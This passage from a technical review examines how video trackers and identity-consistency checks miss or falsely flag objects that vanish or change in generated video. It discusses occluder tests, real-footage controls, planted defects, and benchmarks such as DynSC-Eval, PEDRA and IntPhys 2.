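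However, SAM 2 does not follow just any object. Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, tested what happens when its memory does not match the target. They used 100 events from *MOSEv2* in which a target disappeared for at least five frames and then returned. At the first frame after the target's return, they replaced the stored features with those of an object from another video. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.459 to 0.000. SAM 2 usually lost the target and almost never moved to another labelled object.

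This suggests that if a ball comes back as a completely different object, SAM 2 will probably lose it and the check can flag the disappearance. But the substitution was a bigger change than many generator errors, because the foreign memory also came from different surroundings. A ball that comes back slightly redder or with a new stripe is much closer to what SAM 2 has stored, and the experiment did not test how much an object can change before SAM 2 loses it.

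Even a complete mismatch does not always make a tracker lose its target. In a second test, on ten DAVIS 2017 videos where the targets were generally visible, the same substitution lowered the average score from 0.926 to 0.182. SAM 2 still kept the target in two of the ten videos because the current frame contained enough evidence.

### Point trackers and hidden points

A point tracker usually outputs a position for each point in each frame and marks the point as visible or hidden. It has no separate label for a point that no longer exists, so if the generator deletes a ball, the tracker can only mark the points on it as visible or hidden.

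The training data have the same limitation. *Kubric* (Greff, Belletti and colleagues, 2022) presents software that simulates moving objects and renders them as video. To create a training track, the software picks a point on the surface of a 3D object and calculates where that point falls in every frame. The point has a true position even when something covers it, and the software labels it as either visible or not visible. Because the simulated objects do not spontaneously vanish, a tracker that learns from these scenes sees many hidden points but no deleted ones.

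Greff and colleagues also built a simple tracker that finds the best match for a point in a new frame, then searches backwards from that match to the original frame. If the backward search lands more than 48 pixels from the starting point, the tracker marks the point as hidden. It does not check whether an object is in front of the point, so it would probably give a point on a deleted ball the same label as a point behind a cupboard.

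Newer trackers learn to predict visibility from examples instead of using a fixed rule, but the examples still have only two labels. Some trackers also learn from real video. One version of CoTracker3 was trained on Kubric scenes and 15,000 real clips, with other trackers supplying the positions for the real clips. If those trackers tend to continue a path through a gap, CoTracker3 could learn to do the same, and real clips contain no deleted objects that would correct this error.

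Trackers can estimate hidden positions quite well. *Generative Point Tracking with Flow Matching* (Tesfaldet, Harley and colleagues, 2025) tested this on clips from three sets of real videos and one set of simulated ones. A black bar, 100 pixels wide, moved across each clip from left to right, right to left, top to bottom and bottom to top, covering points whose true positions were known from the unedited clip. The scores below show how often each tracker placed points close enough to their true positions, averaged over the four sets. GenPT is the tracker that the paper introduces.

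| Tracker | Visible points | Hidden points |
|---|---|---|
| GenPT | 74.7 | 63.7 |
| CoTracker3, with real training clips | 74.6 | 53.1 |
| LocoTrack | 74.0 | 38.3 |

The trackers are almost equally accurate on visible points but differ widely on hidden ones. A tracker's score on visible points is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will continue a path while the point is hidden.

GenPT can also generate many possible paths for the same point. While the bar covers the point, the paths spread out, but most stay near where the point should be. After the bar passes, they usually come together again if the point is easy to recognise. A few go to similar-looking places elsewhere in the picture.

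In these clips, the object is behind the bar, so the tracker is correct to continue its path. If a generator deletes the ball for 12 frames, a point tracker could produce much the same output, with ten points marked as hidden and moving 15 pixels per frame. A check that does not count hidden points as errors would miss the deletion. A check that uses the positions but ignores visibility would receive an unbroken track. Tesfaldet and colleagues covered objects rather than deleting them, so their results do not show how often this happens.

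### Embeddings that ignore changes

A check can miss a mutation even when the tracker has followed the right object, because some embeddings are meant to stay the same when an object's appearance changes. Re-identification models, which recognise a person or object seen earlier, are typically trained to produce similar embeddings for pictures of the same person in different poses, under different lighting and from different cameras. Some are also trained on pictures of people who have changed clothes. This training helps a tracker recognise someone who returns after a long absence.

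A simplified model shows the cost. Suppose an embedding of length one has two separate parts, one for clothing and one for everything else. The clothing part accounts for a share *c* of the squared length. If a character's clothes change to something unrelated and nothing else changes, only the other part still matches. The embedding distance is then

$$d = 1 - (1-c) = c$$

With a *c* of 0.40, a coat that changes from red to blue between two frames gives a distance of 0.40, which is above DynSC-Eval's threshold of 0.35 for general video. A model that has learned to ignore clothing might have a *c* of only 0.05, so the same change would give a distance of 0.05 and would not be flagged. These values of *c* are invented, and real embeddings do not separate properties this neatly, but the more a model ignores a property, the less it can reveal about errors in that property. A face embedding is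 an extreme case because the coat is not in the crop.

General-purpose image models can also fail to detect damage. He et al. compared several methods of scoring whether an image region still showed the same object, using both good and degraded regions. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, gave high scores to both, possibly because a half-melted cup still fits the caption "a cup".

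Results for DINO, which learns from pictures without captions, depended on how its features were combined. Averaging the features over the crop separated good objects from degraded ones reasonably well. Using the highest values gave high scores to both, while DINO's single summary of the image gave low scores even to good matches. The same image model can therefore hide a defect or cause a false alarm. Averaging over time can also hide a defect, since DynSC-Eval's pairwise averages may dilute a change that lasts only one frame.

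A more sensitive embedding would catch more mutations but also react to turns, shadows and passing hands. One compromise is to use two separate embedding models, a re-identification model to recognise the character after a gap and one more sensitive to colour and texture to look for changes. The second model would still need its own threshold, and its false alarms would need checking.

### Why the same behaviour helps on real video

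People and objects in real footage do not stop existing. If a pedestrian's track ends in the middle of the picture and a similar pedestrian appears a little further on half a second later, usually something blocked the view or the detector failed, so joining the two tracks is nearly always right.

Trackers score better on benchmarks when they switch labels less often. When Zhang and colleagues added ByteTrack's matching method to another tracker, CenterTrack, label switches on their test videos fell from 528 to 144. Since the people in those videos kept their identities, fewer switches meant fewer errors. *ByteTraX* (2026) argues that ByteTrack still reassigns labels too often, and adjusts ByteTrack's thresholds to prioritize continuity.

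On generated video, a gap may also mean that the generator left the object out. In an invented example, a set of generated clips has 1,000 short gaps, of which 600 come from occlusions, 200 from failed detections and 200 from generator errors. A tracker that bridges every gap handles 800 correctly but hides the 200 generator errors. If it bridges none, all 200 errors are exposed, but the check must then avoid flagging the other 800 gaps as errors. Changing the buffer length changes how many gaps the tracker bridges but cannot separate the causes, because an occlusion and a generator error can both last 12 frames.

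*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that training can lead a model to predict that a hidden object is still there. The paper studies V-JEPA 2, which predicts the features of hidden parts of a video. In some scenes, a box closed over a ball and later opened, and the model had to predict what was inside without seeing it. Before extra training, its prediction was closer to a box with a ball than to an empty box in 5% of scenes. After 3,000 training steps on simulated scenes with boxes, this rose to 100%. In the two matched control conditions, it remained at 0%.

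The trained model predicts the ball correctly in a normal video. But the inside of the box is not part of its input, so its prediction would be the same if a generator had removed the ball.

V-JEPA 2 is not a tracker, and general video training had not given it this expectation. Before the extra training, its largest versions and its smallest all lost a moving ball within 0.3 seconds when the rest of the picture was visible, so we can't assume that every model trained on real video bridges gaps. Trackers that are trained specifically to survive full occlusion, such as PermaTrack, are more likely to bridge a deletion too.

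### Evidence from real changes and impossible events

*Taking Apart and Putting Together* provides the closest measurement of a better tracker hiding changes. It reports that TubeletGraph performed worse when SAM 3 replaced SAM 2.1. In a version of the test with only objects coming apart, TubeletGraph found an average of 3.5% of those events, down from 22.7%. On another dataset, which had 108 real changes, it reported 38 changes, down from 65.

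The same paper introduces TIPO, which examines the outlines in every frame instead of waiting for the track to break. Its F1 score was 44.7 with SAM 2.1 and 42.5 with SAM 3, so changing the tracker made little difference. An identity check that relies on broken tracks may become less sensitive after a tracker upgrade, while one that also examines each frame should be less affected. The tests used real objects that people took apart or put together, so the results do not give a rate for vanished or altered objects in generated video.

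Xie and Alanwar also tested V-JEPA 2 on impossible events, beginning with filmed scenes in which an object leaves a closed hand. Across three datasets and six ways of reading the model's output, its prediction error followed the amount of movement and never picked out the moment that people rated as surprising. A model can thus process an impossible event without usefully signalling that anything is wrong, though this was again a video predictor, not a tracker.

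No one appears to have published a measurement of how often ByteTrack, SAM 2 or CoTracker3 continues a track after a generator deletes or changes an object. The worked examples above follow from how the trackers operate, but they do not show how often generators produce glitches that meet the necessary conditions. A direct test would resemble the black-bar experiment, except that the editor would remove the object and fill the space with background.

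### Looking for an occluder

A check can test whether a gap is legitimate by determining whether something in the scene could have hidden the object. It estimates where the object should be in each missing frame, then looks for another object that covers that place, is closer to the camera and is large enough to explain the whole absence. If the ball crosses bare floor, nothing could have hidden it, and the check should report the gap even if the tracker has restored the old label.

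The object's speed determines how large the occluder must be. A ball of width *w* that moves *v* pixels per frame behind a stationary object of width *W* is completely hidden for about

$$\frac{W-w}{v}$$

frames. For a 20-pixel ball moving 15 pixels per frame, a table leg 30 pixels wide explains an absence of at most one frame. An absence of 12 frames requires an occluder about 200 pixels wide, such as a cupboard. The 200-pixel ball would need one about 380 pixels wide, and the table leg could never hide it completely.

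Depth matters because a check based only on outlines can excuse real defects. Suppose the ball rolls in front of a sofa and the generator deletes it. The sofa's outline now completely covers the ball's expected position. Under the rule suggested by Rakheja and colleagues, which excuses an object fully covered by another, the deletion could pass as an occlusion. Comparing depths avoids this mistake because the sofa is further from the camera than the ball was.

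A depth-estimation model can determine which object is closer, and the check does not need exact distances. But the model can be wrong, especially near edges, and a generated scene may not have consistent depth. When the two estimated depths are nearly equal, the check should record the case as uncertain.

The way an object disappears is also evidence. An object moving behind a stationary occluder disappears from its leading edge backwards over about *w*/*v* frames. The 200-pixel ball would take around 13 frames to disappear behind a cupboard. If it is fully visible in one frame and gone in the next, the cupboard is a poor explanation for its disappearance. This test is less useful for the 20-pixel ball, which can disappear behind the cupboard in one or two frames.

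Partial occlusions can look like damage. When a hand grips a pen, the visible part of the pen may appear as two separate pieces. *Taking Apart and Putting Together* handles this by prompting a segmentation model with a point on each piece to get an outline of the object from each point. If both outlines cover the whole pen, TIPO treats the split as an occlusion. If the pen had really come apart, each outline should cover only its own piece. An identity check could use the same method to decide whether an object has broken apart or is only partly hidden.

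Containers need a separate rule. A coin in a closed fist moves with the hand, so a check that extrapolates the coin's earlier path would look in the wrong place. It might find no occluder there and raise a false alarm. The check should instead follow the fist and look for the coin when the hand opens, allowing that the coin may have fallen out or been taken by the other hand.

An occluder explains only why an object is out of sight, so the check still has to compare the object before and after the gap. If the 20-pixel ball rolls behind a 200-pixel cupboard at 15 pixels per frame, it should begin to emerge about 12 frames after it disappears, unless it slows down, stops or changes direction. If it goes in red and comes out blue, the cupboard doesn't explain the change of colour. Some errors will remain undetectable. If two identical balls go behind the cupboard and the generator swaps them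 there, the visible frames may contain no evidence of the swap.

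## Measuring the check's own errors with real footage and planted defects

To measure how often a check is wrong, researchers need videos for which they already know the right answer. Control footage is real video that they run through the same check. No generator made it, so every flag is a false alarm, and the share of tracks without a flag is the check's specificity. A planted defect is an identity violation that researchers add to a clean video at a known place. Each one the check doesn't flag is a miss, and the share it flags is the check's sensitivity.

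### False alarms on real footage

Suppose someone films a red ball rolling across a real kitchen floor and runs the clips through a check, which flags 12 of 400 tracks. Because the footage is real, all 12 flags are false alarms, so the false-alarm rate is 3% and the specificity is 97%, and nobody has to inspect a frame to calculate them. The clips must be single shots, because a cut can make objects vanish. They should also include ordinary disappearances, such as the ball rolling behind a cupboard, because flagging these is one of the errors the control should measure.

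A control without any flags proves little if it is small. If the check falsely flags a share *q* of tracks, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent tracks is

$$(1-q)^n$$

which is 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. A check that flags none of 300 control tracks could therefore still have a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Tracks from the same clip aren't independent, because one jerk of the camera can break all of them, so the real uncertainty is larger.

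*PEDRA* uses real footage as a control to test how well video generators imitate pedestrians. Its first benchmark starts from 530 frames, sampled at five-second intervals from real recordings of five public places. Five generators continued each frame as a clip of about five seconds, and a box tracker called FairMOT tracked the people in these clips. FairMOT also tracked the people in the real recordings, even though their positions had already been marked by hand. Hand-marked tracks do not contain FairMOT's mistakes, so comparing against them would have made the generated clips look worse.

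*PEDRA* reports the difference between real and generated tracks as an earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. A track either disappears in the middle of the picture or does not, and for a yes-or-no measure like this the distance reduces to

$$E = \frac{|p_{gen} - p_{real}|}{s}$$

Here each *p* is the share of tracks that disappear, and *s* is a scale calculated from the real footage. Averaged over the five places, the distance was 0.130 for LTX-Video, 0.158 for HunyuanVideo, 0.169 for CogVideoX1.5, 0.331 for Wan2.1 and 0.514 for Open-Sora 2.0.

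The formula removes the sign, so a large distance could mean that people vanish more often than in real footage or less often. *PEDRA* also doesn't give the disappearance rate for real footage. If *s* is the standard deviation and 20% of real tracks disappeared, *s* would be 0.4 and a distance of 0.130 would be a gap of about 5 percentage points. The generated rate could be about 25% or 15%. The comparison can show which generators come closest to real footage, but not how often FairMOT loses a real person.

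*PEDRA*'s second benchmark uses 900 clips per generator, made from text prompts. Between 29.1% and 33.6% of tracks disappeared in the middle of the picture, depending on the generator. The real-video entry for this measure is blank in the results table, with a note that the reference data did not go through the necessary processing. An appendix states that the measure was calculated for those data, but gives no result. A result might not have helped anyway, because at least four of the ten reference datasets supply positions from their own annotations instead of from FairMOT.

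FairMOT's share of those disappearances is therefore unknown. If FairMOT lost 28% of people in comparable real footage, the generators would have added little, but if it lost 5%, they would have caused most of the disappearances. The rule may also add to the count because, as printed, it checks where a track ends but not when, so it includes anyone still walking through the middle of the picture when the clip ends.

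*PEDRA* breaks the disappearance rates down by how crowded a scene the prompt asked for:

| Generator | Sparse | Moderate | Crowded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | 12.4% | 25.7% | 30.5% |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 12.9% | 32.7% | 33.1% |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 20.3% | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| HunyuanVideo | 30.7% | 33.4% | 27.9% |
| LTX-Video | 42.3% | 41.7% | 27.2% |

LTX-Video has its highest rate in sparse scenes, where FairMOT should find people easiest to follow. If the tracker's difficulty with crowds were the only cause, all five rates should rise with crowd density. This suggests that something about the generated people is responsible, although they could be vanishing or merely hard to recognise. The rates for crowded scenes may also be too low, because some generators turned dense crowds into a fluid mass in which FairMOT could not pick out individuals, and the check can only count disappearances of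 people it has tracked.

### Matching the control to the generated clips

A control gives the right false-alarm rate only if it is as hard to track as the generated clips. Suppose a check falsely flags 1% of large, slow objects and 10% of small, fast ones. If 90% of the control tracks are large and slow, the control's false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. If only 40% of the generated tracks are large and slow, the rate on those without a generator error is 6.4%, more than three times the control's estimate.

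If the real control footage differs from the generated clips, researchers can choose more similar clips or weight the control's false-alarm rate. For the weighted rate, they group the control tracks by size, speed, blur and crowding, measure the false-alarm rate in each group, and average the rates, weighting each group by its share of the tracks in the generated clips. They should measure speed and size in the frames before any flag, because once a tracker jumps to another object, the measured speed will be wrong.

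Speed here means movement per frame, which depends on the frame rate. The generators in *PEDRA* produce between 16 and 30 frames per second. A person walking at the same pace moves almost twice as far between frames at 16 as at 30, so a control at 30 frames per second would be too easy for clips at 16.

Longer clips also produce more false flags. A check that falsely flags 1% of tracks per second will flag about 5% of five-second tracks and 14% of fifteen-second ones. A generator could seem to get worse in longer videos only because the tracker has more time to fail.

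Real and generated clips that start from the same frame have the same camera, place and people at first, but they can still diverge. In the busiest of *PEDRA*'s five places, FairMOT found an average of 19.1 people per frame in the real video and between 5.5 and 12.9 in the generated ones. Fewer people means fewer crossings, so the real footage was probably harder to track.

Real and generated footage still differ in some ways even after careful matching. If trackers follow a real dog better than a generated one with shimmering fur, the false-alarm rate measured on real footage will underestimate the rate on generated video. A useful second control is a set of generated clips in which several people have looked for identity violations and found none. These clips have generated textures, but reviewers can miss a violation, and a correct detection would then be counted as a false alarm.

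### Checking measurements on real footage

Real footage can also test the measurements that a result depends on. In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated videos follow the laws of physics. They filmed objects falling, steel balls sinking through thick liquids and a steel block sliding down ramps. They tracked each object with SAM 2 and fitted a curve to its positions to calculate a physical constant.

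They first tested the method on their own recordings. The falling objects gave an acceleration of 9.78 metres per second squared, against a true value of 9.81, and the balls in glycerine gave a viscosity of 1.22 pascal-seconds, against 1.2. When Nvidia's video model Cosmos 2.5 continued the recordings of falling objects, the same method gave an average acceleration of only 4.78. Since the method works on the real falls, measurement error is unlikely to explain so large a difference, unless SAM 2 does much worse on the generated frames.

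This control does not provide a false-alarm rate for an identity check. Upadhyay and colleagues filmed in slow motion, so the objects moved only a little between frames, and each scene had one object to follow. A fitted curve also changes little if the tracker misplaces the object in a few frames, while a single such frame may cause an identity check to raise a flag.

*WorldBench* also contains 425 simulated videos with the exact outline of every object in every frame. In 125 of them, something in the scene hides an object at least once, for example when a ball rolls behind a row of columns. These 125 videos could serve as a control because the hidden objects still exist, so any flag for a missing object would be a false alarm. The exact outlines would then show whether SAM 2 lost the object or the check's rules failed to recognise the occlusion.

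### Planting defects in clean video

Zhang and colleagues tested DynSC-Eval by planting defects in simple animations. As in its normal use, Grounding DINO found the objects, SAM 2 followed them and DINOv3, a version of DINO, produced the embeddings. DynSC-Eval summarises the tracks in six scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Spike rate | Share of tracks with at least one sudden appearance, disappearance or mutation |
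| Event rate | Number of such events per 100 seconds of tracked time |
| Mean adjacent drift | Average embedding distance between neighbouring pairs of frames |
| Endpoint drift | Distance between the first four and last four usable frames of a track |
| Mean reference drift | Average distance of each frame from the first four |
| Worst-frame drift | Largest distance of any frame from the first four |

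The spike rate and event rate count flags. The other four are averages over tracks, so they can rise without any flag.

Each animation lasts 30 seconds at 16 frames per second and shows 20 circles, triangles, squares and pentagons. The shapes enter one after another, move smoothly along one of two separate paths, and leave after about ten seconds. Zhang and colleagues planted three kinds of sudden event. Some shapes became five-pointed stars for eight frames and then changed back. Others stayed invisible for the first three seconds of their scheduled time, then appeared already inside the picture. A third group vanished after 6.5 seconds.

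The test animations had sudden events planted in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of their shapes, with three random seeds at each level, for 18 animations in all. Animations with the same seed had the same colours, paths and entry times, so they differed only in the planted events. The spike rate matched the planted share exactly in all 18 animations. Each planted event that DynSC-Eval missed would have lowered the spike rate by 5 percentage points, and each unchanged shape it flagged would have raised it by 5, so errors could have gone unnoticed only if they cancelled out.

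In another set of 18 animations, the affected shapes also slowly turned into a different shape, such as a circle into a triangle, over six seconds. The match was almost as good, with an average error of 0.0028. DynSC-Eval would get this average if it counted one shape too few in one animation and was right in all the others, since 0.05 divided by 18 is 0.0028. The spike rate and the endpoint drift respond to different kinds of defect. When Zhang and colleagues planted only the slow changes, the spike rate stayed at 0.0167 or below, while the endpoint drift rose from 0.096 to 0.250 at the highest planted share.

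For comparison, Zhang and colleagues calculated the subject-consistency score from VBench, a widely used set of tests for generated video. That score compares whole frames instead of following each object, and it hardly changed as the number of planted defects rose.

The experiment shows that the detector, tracker and rules can work together and find obvious defects, but it shows much less about how they perform on difficult video. The shapes are 144 to 168 pixels across in a picture 832 pixels wide, with clean outlines and no texture. A shape that crosses the full width in ten seconds moves about 6 pixels per frame, so its boxes in consecutive frames have an overlap of about 0.92. The star lasts half a second, and its deep notches make it very different from the original shape.

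The perfect score also comes from a small number of objects. Across the three seeds, 30 different shapes had a sudden event at the highest planted share, about ten of each kind. By the same calculation as for control footage, finding all 30 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10%, and finding ten out of ten of one kind is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. The three animations without defects contain 60 tracks. None was flagged, but the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%, even for simple shapes like these.

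Zhang and colleagues give no scores for real video. Across the eight generators they tested on five-second clips, the spike rate ranged from 13.2% for Seedance 2.0 to 36.3% for LTX-Video. Without a control, nobody can tell how much of the 13.2% comes from generator errors. The prompts asked for animals, pedestrians, football matches and driving, and real video of all four is easy to find. The researchers already had suitable driving footage. They trained generators on about 100 hours of it and set aside 3,600 five-second clips to monitor training. Running DynSC-Eval on those clips would have given a false-alarm rate for driving scenes.

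The drift scores need a control because even in the animations, the endpoint drift was 0.096 when nothing had changed. This is possibly because the picture's edge cuts off part of a shape as it enters or leaves, so its first and last frames look different. The edge would also cut off part of a real car driving through the picture, and the car's appearance would change further as it turned and passed through shadows.

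### What averaging in pairs hides

The eight-frame star leaves open whether DynSC-Eval can find shorter defects. Before looking for mutations, it averages the embeddings of frames 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, and scales each average back to length one. Suppose an object's embedding is *a* in every frame except one, where it is *b*, and the distance between *a* and *b* is 1. This means that the two embeddings are at right angles and have nothing in common. The pair with the bad frame has the average

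$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and its distance from a neighbouring pair, which contains only *a*, is

$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.29$$

This is below the general threshold of 0.35, so the object can become something entirely unrelated for one frame without a mutation flag. More generally, a one-frame change of distance *d* shrinks to

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{d}{2}}$$

and this exceeds 0.35 only when *d* is above 1.155. Two embeddings that far apart would have to point in partly opposite directions.

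Longer changes can also go undetected if they start in the middle of a pair. The table gives the largest distance between neighbouring pairs for a change of distance 1.

| Length of the change | Starts with the first frame of a pair | Starts with the second frame of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 frames | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 3 frames | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 frames | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| To the end of the track | 1.00 | 0.29 |

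When a lasting change starts on the second frame of a pair, that pair contains one old frame and one new one, and DynSC-Eval measures two steps of 0.29 instead of one step of 1. An eight-frame change that starts this way also ends in the middle of a pair, so it produces four small steps and no large one. Because the pairs start from the beginning of the track, a generator error will start on the second frame of a pair about half the time.

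This makes the perfect result for the stars surprising. About ten shapes became stars, and they are unlikely to have all done so at the start of a pair. Zhang and colleagues give a threshold of 0.35 for their tests of generators but none for the animations. A lower threshold for the animations would explain the result. SAM 2 may also have lost some shapes when they became stars, causing DynSC-Eval to flag a disappearance instead. Such a track would still count as correct, because the spike rate does not distinguish between kinds of event.

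Smaller changes could be harder to catch. When half the shapes slowly changed, the average endpoint drift was 0.250. If the unchanged half stayed at 0.096, the changed half averaged about 0.40. An abrupt change from a circle to a triangle would therefore be close to the threshold even when it started with a new pair. If it started in the middle of a pair, it would split into two steps of about 0.11 each.

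The worst-frame drift uses single frames, so it would register a one-frame change at full size, but it has no threshold and so never raises a flag. A simple fix would be to calculate the pairs twice, the second time shifted by one frame, and use the larger distance. This would catch the change in every row of the table except the first. To catch one-frame changes, the check would have to compare single frames, which would cause more false alarms from ordinary variation in the embeddings.

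### Violations behind an occluder

In the DynSC-Eval experiment, every planted event happens in plain view. The defects in *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) are impossible events that happen while something in the scene or a camera movement hides the object. The benchmark has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, made with the game engine Unreal Engine to test whether AI models can recognise such events.

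The videos come in sets of four, two possible and two impossible. For example, a set might show a ball rolling behind a kitchen cupboard and coming out the other side. The ball stays red or stays blue in the possible videos, and changes from red to blue or from blue to red in the impossible ones. Each colour appears equally often before and after the cupboard, so neither half of a video alone reveals whether it is impossible. A check can get all four right only by comparing the ball before and after it is hidden.

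The pattern of flags also helps explain why a check fails. A check that flags all four videos probably treats the occlusion as a disappearance. One that flags none may start a new track after the gap and never compare the two balls, or use an embedding that ignores colour.

Bordes and colleagues cover four principles, three of which correspond to identity violations. Objects must continue to exist, keep their shape and move along a continuous path. The fourth principle is solidity. A ball that rolls through a brick violates solidity but remains the same ball, so an identity check should not flag this violation.

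Three people rated each video for plausibility, and their majority verdict was correct for 96.4% of the main set. Most of the violations are therefore visible to an attentive viewer, so missing them is the check's error. The main set has 1,012 videos with published answers. Another 344 have no published answers, so researchers need help from Bordes and colleagues to calculate a check's sensitivity on them.

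A smaller set of 60 videos can test whether a check is stable. It contains three renderings of each scene that differ only in details such as moving clouds or wind. If the check's flags differ between renderings of the same scene, tiny differences in the pixels are enough to change the result.

The original benchmark, *IntPhys* (2018), can be used with any system that gives each clip a plausibility score, including a tracker. An identity check could use the negative of its largest embedding distance or of its longest unexplained gap. The easier way to grade these scores is to compare matched videos, where the possible one only has to score higher than its impossible counterpart. The stricter way, which the survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) calls the absolute error rate, requires possible videos to score higher than impossible ones across all scenes. The stricter result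 is more relevant to generated video, because a generated clip has no matched video to compare against and the check must apply one threshold to every scene.

Hidden violations can be much harder to detect than visible ones. According to *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, the baseline model in the original benchmark had an error rate as low as 0.33 when objects vanished or appeared in view, but 0.5, the same as guessing, when they did so behind an occluder. That model predicts video rather than tracking objects, but the result is a reason to report a check's sensitivity to visible and hidden defects separately.

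### Varying speed, blur and size separately

To find out which conditions cause a check to fail, researchers need the same scene with and without a defect at each combination of speed, blur and size. Two levels of each condition, with and without a defect, give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 groups of clips. The eight groups with a planted defect are used to measure sensitivity, and the eight clean groups are used to measure specificity.

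Speed and blur usually occur together in filmed video, but a high-speed camera can separate them. Suppose a fixed camera records a ball at 240 frames per second and the ball moves 1.5 pixels between frames. An editor can make four versions from the same recording:

| How the editor makes each new frame | Movement per frame | Length of the smear |
|---|---|---|
| Uses every original frame | 1.5 pixels | Up to 1.5 pixels |
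| Averages ten original frames, then moves on by one | 1.5 pixels | About 15 pixels |
| Uses every tenth original frame | 15 pixels | Up to 1.5 pixels |
| Averages ten original frames, then moves on by ten | 15 pixels | About 15 pixels |

Repeating this with balls 200 and 20 pixels wide gives the eight clean groups. For the other eight, the editor deletes the ball for 12 frames. The camera doesn't move, so the editor can cover the ball with the same piece of floor copied from a frame where the ball is elsewhere. Adding a second level of crowding, such as five identical balls in the picture, would double the groups to 32.

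Researchers should calculate results per planted defect instead of per track, so that the results include objects the detector never finds. The editor's list gives the time and kind of each defect, so researchers can count a flag as correct only if it marks a disappearance within a few frames of the deletion.

Without that requirement, a bad check can appear sensitive. In an invented example, researchers run the check on 100 pairs of clips with a small, fast, blurred ball. Each pair has a clean clip and the same clip with a deletion.

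| | Clean clip flagged | Clean clip not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clip with deletion flagged | 50 | 12 |
| Clip with deletion not flagged | 5 | 33 |

The check flags 62 of the 100 clips with a deletion, an apparent sensitivity of 62%, but it also flags 55 of the clean clips. In most of the pairs, it probably lost the ball because of the blur and would have raised the flag with or without the deletion. Counting only flags that match the time of the deletion would remove most of these accidental successes.

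The size of each group limits how small a difference researchers can detect. If the check finds 80 of 100 planted defects, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 100 clips in each of the 16 groups, the test needs 1,600 clips. That is enough to detect that blur halves the sensitivity for small objects, but not enough to detect a 3-point drop.

### Editing traces and natural defects

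Editing can leave traces. The patch of floor that covers the erased ball may be slightly softer than its surroundings or have a faint edge, and the ball's shadow may remain. Re-saving the edited clip adds compression noise. If a check reacts to these traces, it will find planted defects more easily than real ones.

*Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* warns that an AI model trained on impossible videos could learn to recognise them by a statistical feature unrelated to plausibility. *IntPhys* avoids this by including only possible events in its training set. Someone who adjusts a check's threshold until it finds every planted defect runs a similar risk and should test the final threshold on defects made by a different method.

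A sham edit can show whether traces of editing affect the check. The editor cuts the ball out and puts it back in the same place, or patches a piece of empty floor beside it, and saves the clip with the same settings. Nothing in the scene has changed, so if the check flags more of these clips than untouched ones, the editing is causing the extra flags. Rendered scenes largely avoid this problem because the software draws the clean and defective versions in the same way, and when it leaves out the ball, it also leaves out the shadow and reflection.

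A clean deletion, however, may not resemble what generators do. *PEDRA* shows people turning ghostly before they vanish, and others merging into one another. A tracker may lose a ball that an editor removes but keep following one that fades into a stain on the floor. Sensitivity measured on planted deletions would then overstate the check's sensitivity to generator errors. It could also understate it, since a generator that drops an object may distort everything around it and make the error easier to notice. Planting fades, mergers and partial changes as well as deletions would make the test more realistic. Planting them in generated clips that reviewers have found free of defects would preserve the look of generated video.

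Researchers can measure the remaining gap by having people find natural errors in generated clips and counting how many the check flags. The reviewers must watch a random sample of clips without knowing the check's results. If they watch only flagged clips, they will never see an error that the check missed, and its sensitivity will seem to be 100%.

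## Finding the cause of a single flag

Error rates describe a check's results over many tracks, but they don't show what caused a particular flag. Someone who wants to repair a clip, or train a generator on the flag, needs to know whether the object really disappeared. A sequence of tests, starting with the one that takes the least work, can often settle this.

The kitchen ball is 20 pixels wide in a clip of 120 frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Its track ends in frame 39, near the middle of the picture. A bouncing ball is fastest close to the floor, so it should move about 60 pixels per frame in frames 40 to 42. By frame 46, near the top of its bounce, it should be slow and sharp again. Either the generator left the ball out, or the tracker lost it when it blurred into a pale streak 80 pixels long.

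### Ruling out a lawful disappearance

If the object had a good reason to leave view, the remaining tests are unnecessary. Ling, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *VMBench*, a benchmark for motion in generated video, include this step in what they call the temporal coherence score. They first use Grounded SAM 2, which combines Grounding DINO with SAM 2, to outline the objects and give each one a lasting label. If an object's track breaks, CoTracker follows many points on that object, and a set of rules examines the paths of the points. *VMBench* excuses the break in three situations:

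- The object goes behind an obstacle or comes back from behind one.
- The object enters or leaves through the edge of the frame.
- The object looks larger or smaller because its distance from the camera changes.

The score is the share of objects without an unexplained break:

$$TCS = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[A_i \land \lnot R_i]$$

Here *N* is the number of objects, *A* is true if the object's track breaks, and *R* is true if one of the rules explains the break. If the kitchen contains the ball and three other objects, an unexplained break in the ball's track gives a score of 0.75. Three breaks in the same track also give 0.75, and so does a break that the tracker caused.

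CoTracker examines only broken tracks, so it can help to clear a false alarm, but it does not check a track that SAM 2 carried across a real glitch. Ling and colleagues also describe the rules without giving thresholds, so anyone who applies them must decide how close to the edge an object has to be.

The ball was about 540 pixels from the nearest edge, so even at 60 pixels per frame it would need nine frames to leave the picture. At that speed, a table leg 30 pixels wide would hide it completely for less than one frame. Distance doesn't explain the loss either. An object's width in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, so the ball would have to be four times as far away to shrink from 20 pixels to 5. That would take many frames, and its boxes would have started shrinking before frame 39.

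*ChronoMagic-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for time-lapse video, uses a less specific method. It first estimates which way the camera or objects are moving, so that points leaving view because of that movement do not count against the video. It then counts the tracked points that go missing in each frame. This works better for whole scenes than for single objects. With a 30 by 30 grid of points, neighbouring points in the kitchen clip would be 64 pixels apart horizontally and 36 vertically, so a 20-pixel ball would usually contain none.

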